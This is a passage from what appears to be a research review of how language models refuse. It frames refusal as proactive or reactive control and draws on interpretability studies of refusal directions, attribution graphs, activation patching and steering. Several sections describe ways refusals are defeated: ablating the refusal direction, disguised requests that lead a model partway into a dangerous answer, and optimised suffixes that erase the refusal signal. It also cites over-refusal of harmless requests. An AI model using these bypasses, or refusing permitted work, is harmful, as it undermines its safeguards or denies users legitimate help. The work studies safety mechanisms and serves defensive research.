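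Combining trigger and preparation gives four accounts that experiments could tell apart.

| Account | Trigger | Does a compliant answer form? | Observation that would count for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standing disposition | Context before the request, or a trained default | No | Activations favour refusal before the request begins, and changing them alters responses to many unrelated requests |
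| 2. Recognition while reading | The request | No | Removing the harm signal at the request stops the refusal, and with the signal intact no compliant answer leads at any layer |
| 3. Override within a pass | The request | Yes, in the middle layers | A compliant token leads mid-network and then loses, and blocking the later layers' contribution releases it |
| 4. Stopping partway | The model's own output | Yes, in the response or the reasoning | The model starts to comply, and fresh continuations from before the turn often do comply |

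Early non-generation can come from a standing disposition or from the model recognizing, as it reads a request, that it should refuse. Late override can happen within a single forward pass or when the model stops partway through a response. One model may use different routes for different requests, or more than one at once.

The account of a standing disposition needs the most care, because any model with safety training has a disposition to refuse stored in its weights. The account is distinctive only if it is about activations that are in place before the request. If those activations favour refusal by default, refusal is the prepotent response, and something has to intervene for the model to answer.

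To show that recognition happened while reading, researchers must show that no compliant answer formed, and a method that detects none may have missed one.

For override within a pass, there is a ready-made measure in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025). They asked models for facts with a tempting wrong answer, such as the capital of Illinois, which is Springfield and not the much larger Chicago. At each layer they used the logit lens to compute the log-odds of the right answer over the tempting one. If m is the lowest value at any layer, and it is below zero, then

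change of mind = min(0, final log-odds) − m

and otherwise the score is zero. Suppose the log-odds at four successive layers are −1, −3, 0.5 and 2. The lowest is −3 and the final value is positive, so the score is 0 − (−3) = 3. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead, here the third.

OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized open model, tended to favour the tempting but wrong city in its middle layers and the correct one in later layers. The small GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, while the very large Llama 3.1 405B favoured the correct one throughout. Hu and colleagues did not study refusal, but their formula would also work with a refusal word in place of "Springfield" and a compliant word in place of "Chicago". Their results suggest that an override found in a mid-sized model might be absent from a larger one.

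A high score would not be enough. *First Token Matters* shows that "Okay" can rank top in a reasoning model that goes on to refuse, so the compliant word has to be one that leads to compliance. The layer where a refusal word first ranks top is also not necessarily where the model decides to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that "sorry" first ranked top at block 22 or 23 of a 28-block Qwen model, and cautions that this does not identify a causal decision point. Earlier layers might have already determined the refusal in a form the lens can't read, which is why the table also requires an intervention on the later layers.

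Researchers can test for stopping partway with the resampling method of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who cut a chain of thought after each sentence, generated ten new continuations from each cut, and scored the final responses. If all ten continuations from the prompt alone refuse, the request itself probably determines the refusal, even if the chain's opening sentences look cooperative. If most of them comply, and refusals become common only after the fourth sentence, something in the chain up to that point caused the change. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts for which different chains led to different outcomes, so their results can't show how often the chain matters for requests in general.

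### Three cases

Suppose a shop's system prompt tells its assistant not to give medical advice, and a customer asks about headache tablets. This looks like the clearest case of proactive control because the rule comes before the request. But the model still has to recognise the question as medical, so both the rule and the request contribute to the trigger. The activations before the request will differ from those of an assistant without the rule simply because the text differs, so this difference alone doesn't show an active goal. A change in how the model processes whatever comes next would be better evidence.

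*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) offers two hypotheses about safety prompts: that they help a model recognise harmful requests, or that they make it more likely to refuse requests it already recognises. Signal detection theory provides a related distinction, between discriminability (how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests) and response bias (how ready it is to refuse anything). Discriminability is

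d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful requests) − z(refusal rate on harmless ones)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2. If a system prompt raises those rates to 97.7% and 50%, then d′ = 2 − 0 = 2, so the model refuses more but is no better at telling the two apart. If only the first rate rises, d′ becomes 3.

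*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found a larger effect on bias than on discriminability, which fits a standing disposition. The system prompt in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) may work differently. That paper tested requests whose harm emerges only when the model combines separate pieces of information, and the prompt instructed models to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding. With the prompt, GPT-oss-20b's rate of safe responses rose from 68% to 97%. The effect on refusals of harmless but sensitive questions varied by model. An instruction like this is partly proactive and partly reactive because it sets up a reaction in advance.

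When a plainly harmful request comes with no system prompt, the request triggers the refusal, so the refusal is reactive by the argument above. Whether an answer formed inside the model is a separate question that we can't answer from the response, so looking inside the model matters most in this case.

IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* recounts a case from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which a disguised request led the model to begin a dangerous answer, which it then refused to complete. The model had clearly begun to comply, but what triggered the refusal is less certain. The model's own words may have made the topic plain for the first time, or a signal already present at the request may have taken several tokens to stop the answer. Removing that signal at the request, while leaving the partial answer in place, could help distinguish these explanations.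 The refusal comes late by token position, but in the forward pass that produced its first word, that word may have been the top prediction from an early layer onward.

### Is depth a kind of time?

Treating depth as time has some support from human data. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) measured how far through the layers a model's prediction of each word keeps changing, using ten models and about 82,000 words of English. People read words whose predictions settled late more slowly than equally surprising words whose predictions settled early. The effect is small. Adding depth improved reading-time predictions about a third as much as adding the model's uncertainty about the next word did, and the gain varied so much between collections of text that its average was not clearly above zero.

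Besides a correlation with reading speed, Braver's distinction requires that a model can hold something active over an interval, along either ordering. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. They asked each model to copy a sentence exactly while thinking about an unrelated concept, such as bread, and measured how strongly the model's activations pointed along that concept's direction. Most models could strengthen the concept's activation on request and adjust its strength on a scale from 1 to 4.

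Most models could also place a concept in a chosen part of the sentence. When told to think of bread only at the beginning, once in the middle or only at the end, they showed a stronger signal in that part, most reliably at the end. The difference between that part and the others, in units of ordinary variation between sentences, ranged from 0.18 for GPT-OSS 20B to 6.77 for Olmo 3.1 32B. But when the instruction named a layer, no model could concentrate the concept in that layer. The best score was 0.054, and the researchers had set full control at 5. They suggest that the architecture explains this, because control works best in the deep half of the network and "layers cannot write upstream of themselves".

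A commenter on the forum version, *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, objected that the models may just be storing a description of the task (the topic, its strength, the part of the sentence) that shapes later processing, rather than controlling their activations. This objection matters for claims about introspection but much less here, because such a stored description is close to what Braver means by a goal.

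A model may also control its processing partly through the text it writes. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) found much weaker control when models could not choose the tokens they wrote, and almost none in the early layers. This makes sense if late layers can influence early ones only through those tokens.

Token position therefore behaves like time in Braver's framework, because a model can keep something active for one stretch of text and drop it in the next. Depth is more like the fraction of a second between seeing an arrow and pressing a button. Events in that interval happen in a definite order, but nobody can decide to think of bread only between the 80th and 90th millisecond. A model's failure to target a layer when asked also doesn't count against an override in the late layers, since training could still put a suppressing mechanism at layer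 28.

The terms "proactive" and "reactive" are best kept for token position, because a model could hold a goal across a span of tokens. Within a single forward pass, it is more useful to ask whether a compliant answer was the leading candidate before refusal was.

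## Recognising harm while the request is read

If a model refuses because it recognises harm while reading, its activations should distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before it starts to respond. Several groups have found signals that do this. It is harder to tell what these signals represent, because activity at the end of a request could reflect the harm in it, a plan to refuse it, or just alarming words.

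### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the recognition of harm from the plan to refuse in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They compared the last token of the request, where the model has read all of it for the first time, with the last token of the chat template, where the model predicts the first word of its reply.

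Because harm and refusal usually occur together, the researchers also collected mismatches, meaning harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. All were plain requests with no tricks in the wording. At each layer, they found the centre of the refused harmful requests and the centre of the accepted harmless ones, then checked which centre each mismatch was closer to:

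score = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, accepted harmless)

Here h is the activation, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose a harmful request that the model accepted has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 at its last token. The score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the request groups with the harmful requests. If the similarities at the last template token are 0.5 and 0.7, the score there is −0.2, and the request groups with those that the model answers.

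In all three models, Zhao and colleagues found that mismatches (harmful requests accepted or harmless ones refused) grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request and by the model's behaviour at the end of the template. According to the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, no neighbouring position sorted both kinds of mismatch by harm in every model. Models also refused harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the request were missing, which suggests that they sometimes form the refusal at those tokens.

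The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, that a model might accept a harmful request because it has misjudged it as harmless. In that case, the grouping at the template would also reflect its judgement of harm. They tested this with steering. Their harmfulness direction is the difference between the harmful and harmless centres at the end of the request, and they took a refusal direction from the end of the template. Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things.

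They therefore gave the model a task in which a refusing word has another meaning. After each request they asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Zhao and colleagues report these typical answers:

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
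| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmless row is weak evidence about the refusal direction, since the model would have answered "No" anyway. The harmful row is stronger evidence, because adding the direction there makes the model answer that a harmful request could not cause harm. If the direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely, so it seems to promote words of refusal regardless of their meaning in context.

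In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees, but this figure depends on where it is measured. *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B the similarity varies across layers and the directions diverge most in the late layers. It found a similar structure in five model families.

### Is it more than the wording?

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated the comparison on 15 open models, with 38 ways of reading harm from the activations. They treat any such reading as a mixture:

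score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise

The judgment depends on features of the request that bear on harm, and the plan depends on how likely the particular model is to refuse. The researchers couldn't work out a and b from the score because the judgment and the plan both depend on the same request, so they used prompts on which two models disagree.

Take the prompts that exactly one of models A and B refused. Let π(A) be the probability that A's harm score is higher for a prompt A refused than for one A answered, and define π(B) in the same way. The disagreement statistic is

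Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If both models scored harm identically, regardless of their own decisions, any prompt that raised π(A) would lower π(B) by the same amount. For example, π(A) might be 0.7 and π(B) 0.3, which gives Π = 0. If each model's score follows its own refusals, Π is positive. As a benchmark, using the probability that a model's first word is a refusing one as the score gives a Π of 0.45 to 0.49.

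In this and two related tests, the reading at the end of the request was largely independent of the model's own decision whether to refuse, while the reading at the end of the template varied with that decision. This supports the separation Zhao and colleagues reported, with evidence from many more models. The tests cannot rule out that the reading at the end of the request reflects a plan to refuse that all the models share, although each pair of models disagreed on at least 115 prompts.

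The same study gives a reason to be careful with the word "recognition". Zhao and colleagues built a harm detector, Latent Guard, from their signal. On harmful requests that used persuasion, it was 75% accurate with Qwen2, against 17.8% for a dedicated safety classifier. Mishra and colleagues compared it with a much simpler program that uses only the words and word pairs in a prompt, giving more weight to rare ones. On reworded requests, this program was better than Latent Guard at ranking requests by harm in all 15 models. Other probes of the same activations did about as well as classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, which are general-purpose numerical summaries of a text.

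Activations at the end of a request contain information about harm, but perhaps no more than the wording supports. Activations at the end of the template are more informative. At the same false-alarm rate, readings there identified 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. But this gain follows the refusal decision, and part of it comes from refusals that phrase-matching had counted as answers.

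### From particular harms to a harmful request

A probe gives one number per request and doesn't show the steps between the words and the refusal. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to map those steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement model in which 30 million features, many of them interpretable, take the place of the MLP layers. For a given prompt, they could then estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word. The resulting map is called an attribution graph. Claude's refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers traced backwards from that word.

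In the graph for a direct request about making a weapon, the weapon's name activates features for weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making that weapon, which activate features for dangerous weapon requests. Those features, together with features for a conversation between a user and an assistant, activate general "harmful request" and refusal features, which promote "I".

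Another request was for an advertisement about cleaning with two household products that give off a toxic gas when mixed. Claude will write an advertisement for either product alone, so neither name is enough to cause the refusal. The model has to consider the two products together, so there is more reason to call the process recognition than if the request had contained a single alarming word.

Lindsey and colleagues also estimated how features connect across prompts in general. Features for particular harms, such as backdoors in hacking, respond mostly to ordinary text and feed into the general harmful-request features. The general features respond mostly when a user in a conversation asks for something harmful. When the researchers trained feature dictionaries only on pretraining text, they found very few refusal features. They suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining,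 and that finetuning then links these together into a general feature that triggers refusal. They studied a model whose training had finished, so this is a hypothesis about what happened during training.

In this scheme, a model can represent a dangerous topic without representing a dangerous request. For example, when Claude began to answer the disguised request before refusing, it spelled out a weapon's name letter by letter without first representing the whole word. After it wrote the name, two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active on it, but only at about 30% and 10% of their strength for the direct request. The features for making the weapon were not yet active. Turning one of them on at that token, at ten times its later natural strength, activated the harmful-request features and could make Claude refuse at once. Turning on general features for the weapon's name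 raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most and never made it the most likely response. A probe for dangerous topics might therefore have detected "harm" here before the model had combined the information it needed to refuse.

The researchers got satisfying graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the graphs shown here are selected from those successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why attention failed to connect the weapon with the request to make it.

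### Working back from the refusal direction

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a short project that started from the refusal direction and looked for earlier features that could strengthen it. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers measured how far the layer-15 activation at the last template token points along the refusal direction. Call this amount R. They then calculated the gradient of R at layer 5, which shows how a small change to each token's activation there would change R. For a feature with direction d, they added up the effects over all the prompt's tokens:

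relative gradient = Σᵢ gᵢ · d

where gᵢ is the gradient at token i. To use invented numbers, suppose the gradients at two tokens are (2, 1) and (1, 0), and d is (0.6, 0.8). The products are 2.0 and 0.6, so the total is 2.6. Increasing the feature by 0.1 at both tokens would raise R by about 0.26.

The researchers tried three prompts written to be near the border of refusal, and the model answered all three. For one, which asked for a strategy for hugging a person, the features with the highest totals included sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while those with the most negative totals included social gestures and farewells. When the researchers added the sexual-content feature, the model refused and cited sexually explicit content. When they added a "scam" feature to a question about getting paid by a client, the model refused to explain how to scam people. They steered only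 at the prompt's tokens, so the intervention directly changed how the model processed the request and affected what it wrote only indirectly.

A commenter objected that a model may decide to refuse first and invent a reason afterwards, so the wording of a refusal is weak evidence of its cause. The gradient evidence doesn't depend on that wording, but it identifies features that would increase refusal if they were stronger, whether or not they are active on the prompt. The model had not refused anything in this study, so the features found are only possible triggers. The study used three hand-made prompts and a layer that the researchers say they chose arbitrarily.

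In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study actual refusals in two open chat models. They describe harm features as indirect, upstream triggers of refusal features. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for sets of features whose removal stops a refusal. Across 861 harmful prompts, they found 110 such features in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,538 in Gemma 2 2B. Some concerned harm and violence, but most concerned programming constructs and punctuation, going by their automatic descriptions.

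Many of these critical features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts in question. When the researchers lesioned only the active features, Llama's refusal stopped on 372 prompts instead of about 600. Prakash and colleagues infer that inactive features switch on as backups when the lesion removes earlier ones. If so, when a model still refuses after losing a harm feature, that doesn't prove the feature was unused in the intact model. Neurologists have the same difficulty when another brain region takes over from a damaged one.

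### Tracing refusal back through the request

Activation patching can show where in a request a signal that can cause refusal first appears. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ only in the word that makes one harmful, such as a how-to question about a weapon and the same question about a cake. They patched activations from the harmful run into the harmless one at one token position and three consecutive layers at a time, covering every position and every window of layers, and checked after each patch whether the model refused.

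They required a full refusal because some patches made the model begin with "I'm" but continue with "happy" instead of "sorry". The two runs are identical before the differing word, so patching there changes nothing, which is a useful check on the set-up.

In a detailed example on Qwen2.5 3B, patching at the harmful word had a strong effect from the shallow layers onward. At the next token, it did almost nothing in the shallow layers and had its strongest effect in the intermediate ones. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last position, without reaching the earlier peak. The same pattern appeared across 40 varied pairs lined up by their harmful words. The effective layers also got deeper at later tokens. Hu and colleagues call the whole pattern a refusal trajectory.

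A follow-up with 160 pairs compared the token after the harmful word with the final token in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Patching a single token across three layers of Llama triggered refusal in over 60% of pairs at the earlier position, at best, but only about 30% at the final one. When the patch covered six tokens, the final position triggered refusal slightly more often. The prompts were short, so a six-token patch ending at the last position often included the tokens just after the harmful word.

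The effect at the harmful word is the least surprising, since copying its shallow activations is close to putting the word into the harmless prompt. The peak at the next token requires some processing, because that token is the same in both prompts and any difference there must have come through attention. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model constructs its refusal at this point. But the patch might only supply a strong representation of the harmful content, which later positions use to compute the refusal. In a short question, the token after the harmful word may be the question mark that ends the request, and Zhao and colleagues found that the last token of a request represents harmfulness but not refusal. Patching shows that the activation is enough to cause a refusal, which is expected under both interpretations.

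Later text cannot erase the trace that a harmful word leaves in the activations at that word, because the attention mask keeps later tokens from changing earlier activations. A user who adds text after a harmful request to get the model to comply can change the activations at the added text and at the template, but not those at the harmful word. But text before the word can change how the model processes it, and Hu and colleagues note that a request in a code the model fails to decode may leave no trace at all.

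They tested this with SALO, a detector that reads the middle layers at every token of the prompt. The attacks added a computer-optimised string to the end of harmful requests. With both detectors set to wrongly flag 10% of a set of benign prompts, SALO flagged 85% of the attacked requests to Llama 3.1 8B, while a fixed refusal direction read at the last position flagged 0.4%. The information clearly survived in the earlier tokens after the attacks had removed most of what this direction measures at the end. But SALO is a trained network that reads the harmful words' own activations, so it could be detecting the content of the request even if the model never began to refuse.

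### From early recognition to early control

It is tempting to argue from these experiments that a model exercises control early:

1. Features related to harm become active before the response begins.
2. Therefore, the model's control over the response begins before the response does.

The argument fails as it stands, because a model can recognise harm without exercising control. In the mismatches Zhao and colleagues found, the model accepted harmful requests even though their activations still grouped with those of other harmful requests. They also found that finetuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed how it represented harm internally.

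Something similar happens in the text of replies. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that take images as well as text, scores recognition and refusal separately:

| | Refuses | Does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the harm | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
| Misses the harm | Blind refusal | Deflection |

Informed compliance, in which a model recognises the harm but complies anyway, is the counterexample to the argument. Models can also refuse blindly, without understanding the danger, so a refusal doesn't establish that the model understood it. An AI judge assigns these labels by reading the response, so a model that recognised harm without mentioning it would count as having missed it.

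Early recognition of harm does not show that control is proactive, even when the model goes on to refuse. Steering with the harmfulness direction and patching at the harmful word both cause refusals, so it is reasonable to think that recognition often causes refusal. But recognition that happens early may not affect the response until later. In the AX-CPT, people see the cue letter early whether they use proactive or reactive control, and differ in what they do with it before the probe. A brain scan that showed only that they had seen the cue would not show which kind of control they were using.

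Suppose a 32-layer model represents the harm in a request by layer 12 at the request's last token. In early non-generation, attention might copy this signal to the template tokens at layer 13 and steer the remaining layers away from an answer. In late override, the computation at the template tokens might start to favour "Sure" before a head at layer 27 copies in the same signal and reverses the outcome. The request triggers the refusal in both cases, and a probe at the end of the request would give identical readings.

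The argument also requires that the harm signal redirect processing before a compliant answer becomes the most likely response, and that the refusal depend on that redirection. Testing this dependence requires removing the signal. Hu and colleagues say that their patching gives evidence of sufficiency but doesn't fully identify the necessary components. The backup features that Prakash and colleagues describe also make the results of removal harder to interpret.

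The order of events is even less certain. The movement towards deeper layers at later tokens could reflect a refusal that builds steadily, or a harm signal that isn't used until a late layer. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found that harm is easiest to detect in the middle layers of a multilingual model, in a direction almost perpendicular to the late change that accompanies refusal. There are enough layers between recognising harm and writing a refusal for a compliant answer to form, but the finding doesn't show that one does.

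## The refusal direction and refusal by default

A model that has detected harm in a request still has to turn that detection into a refusal. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found that this step depends heavily on a single direction in the residual stream. Much of the later work on how models refuse builds on or disputes that result.

The researchers tested the difference-in-means directions from every layer on a separate set of requests and kept the most effective one. Adding it makes models refuse harmless requests, like the one about yoga, and removing it makes them much less likely to refuse harmful ones.

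### What the direction shows about timing

The experiment removed the refusal direction at every layer and every token position. This one change affected refusals of many kinds of harmful request, so those refusals seem to depend on the same direction. But the experiment can't show at what point the direction causes refusal, because the result would be the same whether it carried a disposition that was active before the request, a harm signal from the request itself, a late override of the answer's first word, or a signal that stops an answer after three sentences.

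Adding the direction is slightly more informative about depth. The researchers added it at only one layer, so the later layers must be able to turn the signal into a refusal. But they added it at every token position, so the result doesn't show at which positions the signal matters. It also doesn't show that the model normally produces the signal at that layer.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction for convenience, but allow that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Zhao and colleagues distinguish harmfulness from refusal, and their work suggests that a direction taken from the end of the template is more closely tied to refusal. It doesn't establish when the model starts to use that direction.

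### The search for a refusal circuit

The researchers originally wanted to map the components that compute the direction and act on it, which would reveal more about timing. In *Refusal mechanisms*, a December 2023 study of Llama 2 7B, Arditi and Obeso found a small set of attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) that could make the model refuse harmless requests. But Arditi reported in a comment that the model still strongly refused harmful requests with those heads disabled, so it must have had other ways to produce refusals.

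*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 forum post by the same group, describes a similar disappointment with patching, which had produced the "rough outlines of a circuit" but little insight. The researchers still did not fully understand how a model computes the direction from a request or turns it into words. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later described the single direction as a fallback idea.

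Tan had no more success with a small Google model in *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*. Tan used pairs of requests that differ in one word and measured how far the activations pointed along the refusal direction at each layer. Harmful and harmless requests scored the same up to layer 3, and the gap between them grew until about layer 12 of 18. This is evidence of the depth at which the difference develops, because Tan measured the direction instead of removing it. But many components contributed to the growth, and patching one block at a time had almost no effect, partly because other blocks compensated. Tan called the project a largely negative result and doubted that a crisp refusal circuit exists.

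Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, examined all the attention and MLP components before the layer where the refusal direction is most effective. In four open models, lesioning 28% to 48% of these components had 88% to 101% of the effect of lesioning the direction in the residual stream. Refusal therefore depends on many components, but not on all of them equally.

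In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) studied political censorship and refusals of harmful requests, using 120 pairs of sensitive and matched ordinary prompts. In Qwen3-8B, a signal that the content is sensitive forms at layers 15 and 16. A head in layer 17, which Frank calls the gate, then starts a cascade that heads in later layers amplify towards refusal. On politically sensitive prompts, the gate attends mainly to the sensitive word, while on matched ordinary prompts it attends to punctuation.

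The gate contributes less than 1% of the final refusal signal, which helps explain why searches for the largest contributors did not find it. When Frank disabled it, five of the six later heads tested contributed less, although none of the cascades Frank studied depended entirely on its gate. When Frank disabled the corresponding head in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the model still refused all 30 test prompts, so there must be other ways to start a refusal, as in Llama 2.

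Frank's sequence fits reactive control better than proactive control because something in the request triggers it. The sequence doesn't show whether a compliant answer was forming in the meantime.

### Many directions, one knob

Arditi and colleagues treated refusal as one behaviour, but models also refuse because a question is incomplete, because they lack an ability, or because the user has mistaken them for a person. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for safety refusals were closer to each other than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

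Yet when Joad and colleagues steered with these directions, all eleven had nearly the same effect. The test set contained 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. After strong steering with the direction for questions that treat the model as human, Gemma refused 100% of the first group and 97% of the second. Its accuracy barely changed:

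(1.00 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.515

In the terms of signal detection theory, steering changed the model's response bias and not its ability to tell the two groups apart.

At this strength, every direction produced refusal rates close to 100%, which left little room for the rates to differ. With weaker steering, the directions for missing information and missing abilities took effect slightly more gradually but followed the same trade-off. The directions differed most clearly in how they made the model refuse, with one producing short expressions of confusion and another producing moral judgements.

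This may be because the eleven kinds of refusal share a core of features, as an analysis with sparse autoencoders found, while each also has some features of its own that affect its style or subject matter. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of about 30% to 50% on the other kinds, so those must partly depend on something else. Lindsey and colleagues also found more than one group of refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they took as a sign that the refusal mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

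*Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, 2025) argues for a stronger claim, that refusal is nonlinear and multidimensional and varies with architecture and layer. Its evidence is low-dimensional maps of the activations of six models. But these maps describe how activations are spread out, and the spread could have a complicated shape even if one direction had most of the influence over whether the model refuses.

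### Do different refusals separate early or late?

If different refusals share a mechanism, it helps to know at what depth. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, they lesioned the features associated with each kind of refusal at three depths. A second model rated how far each response complied, from 0 to 5.

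| Layer of the lesion | Harm features: change in compliance with harmful requests | Self-reference features: change in compliance with questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| 20 | +0.85 | +0.20 |
| 31 | +0.75 | +0.20 |

The harm features had almost no effect at layer 9 and a large one from layer 20 onwards, while the self-reference features had a small effect throughout. At layer 31, lesioning the harm features also raised compliance with questions about the model, by 0.65. Khindkar and Povarova favour two separate circuits over two detectors that feed a shared circuit. Their evidence is thin because they had only 10 to 20 test prompts in each category, and the 95% interval for the self-reference effect at layer 20 runs from −0.15 to +0.55, so there may be no effect. The overlap at layer 31 could also arise if the two kinds of refusal shared a late stage that produces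 the wording.

Another experiment from the same paper shows that the harm direction affects wording. Adding it to questions about the model that the model was already refusing left most of the refusals in place, but raised the rate of terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about depth. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, another asks for something it shouldn't provide, and each has an answerable counterpart. For example, the first might ask for a fictional person's phone number and the second for a real person's private number. Subtracting the activations for the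 answerable prompts from those for their counterparts gives one direction for knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals.

The similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, between a quarter and halfway through the layers. Differences related to the reason for refusing became pronounced only in the last few layers. Son and colleagues call this pattern "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model commits to refusing before it settles on a reason.

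They also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common direction halfway between them. This sounds like further evidence, but it follows from the similarity. For two unit vectors with cosine similarity c, the part of each that lies along the midpoint is

√((1 + c) / 2)

With c = 0.79 the score is 0.95, and with c = 0.70 it is 0.92. Even two perpendicular directions (c = 0) would score 0.71.

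A better test was whether a probe trained on one kind of refusal could detect the other. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. Guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component.

"Commit" may be too strong a word for what happens in the earlier layers. The shared direction promotes words such as "sorry" and suppresses "sure", but the researchers measured this at the final layer. Halfway through the network, the shared signal could indicate only that something is wrong with the request. Steering at the layer of greatest similarity generally increased refusals, especially in Llama, but adding a harmfulness direction also increases them.

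The two studies disagree about whether refusals converge or diverge across the model's layers. They compared different kinds of refusal, and one measured the effects of lesions while the other measured similarity, so both could be right about the cases they studied. Neither finding reveals much about proactive control, because both describe changes across layers in a forward pass that happens after the model has read the request.

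### Does a shared knob mean a shared control mode?

Even if one direction can strengthen or weaken every kind of refusal, the experiments don't support the conclusion that every kind uses the same mode of control. When researchers add a refusal direction, they supply the signal that a trigger would normally have to produce, which removes any difference in how the model would have reached that signal. One refusal might depend on context from before the request and another on a single word in it, and both would respond to steering in the same way.

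The change in response bias is also not evidence of a standing disposition to refuse, because the researchers caused it by adding the same direction to every prompt. It resembles the effect of such a disposition, which would raise refusals of harmful and harmless requests alike.

The shared features also cannot establish whether refusal is proactive or reactive. Joad and colleagues read them only at the position just before the response, and note that features driven by the request may appear earlier. Distinguishing the two modes requires knowing when the features became active, as it does for the prefrontal regions in Braver's account.

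The shared refusal direction is evidence against the idea that each kind of refusal produces its output through an entirely separate mechanism. Different kinds of refusal might still reach the shared mechanism by different routes. The best evidence for this possibility comes from refusals of questions that a model can't answer.

### The "can't answer" default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name the model did not know. When Claude simply continued a sentence about Batkin, with no chat format, it guessed pickleball. In a chat, it apologised and said that it could not find a record of such a person. The researchers traced the first word of the apology back through the network and then compared it with the same question about Michael Jordan. They propose the following mechanism:

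1. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, which promote an apology.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model recognises the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features inhibit both of these groups.
4. When the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive, features that promote an answer determine the next word.

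Refusing is therefore the default, and recognition has to prevent it. In simplified form,

can't answer = max(0, chat format + unknown name − known entity)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chat format adds 5 to the "can't answer" features, an unknown name adds 2, and the known-entity features activated by Jordan's name subtract 6. For Batkin, the total is 5 + 2 − 0 = 7, and the model apologises. Recognising Jordan's name also switches off the unknown-name features, so the total is 5 + 0 − 6 = −1. The "can't answer" features stay at 0, and the model answers "Basketball".

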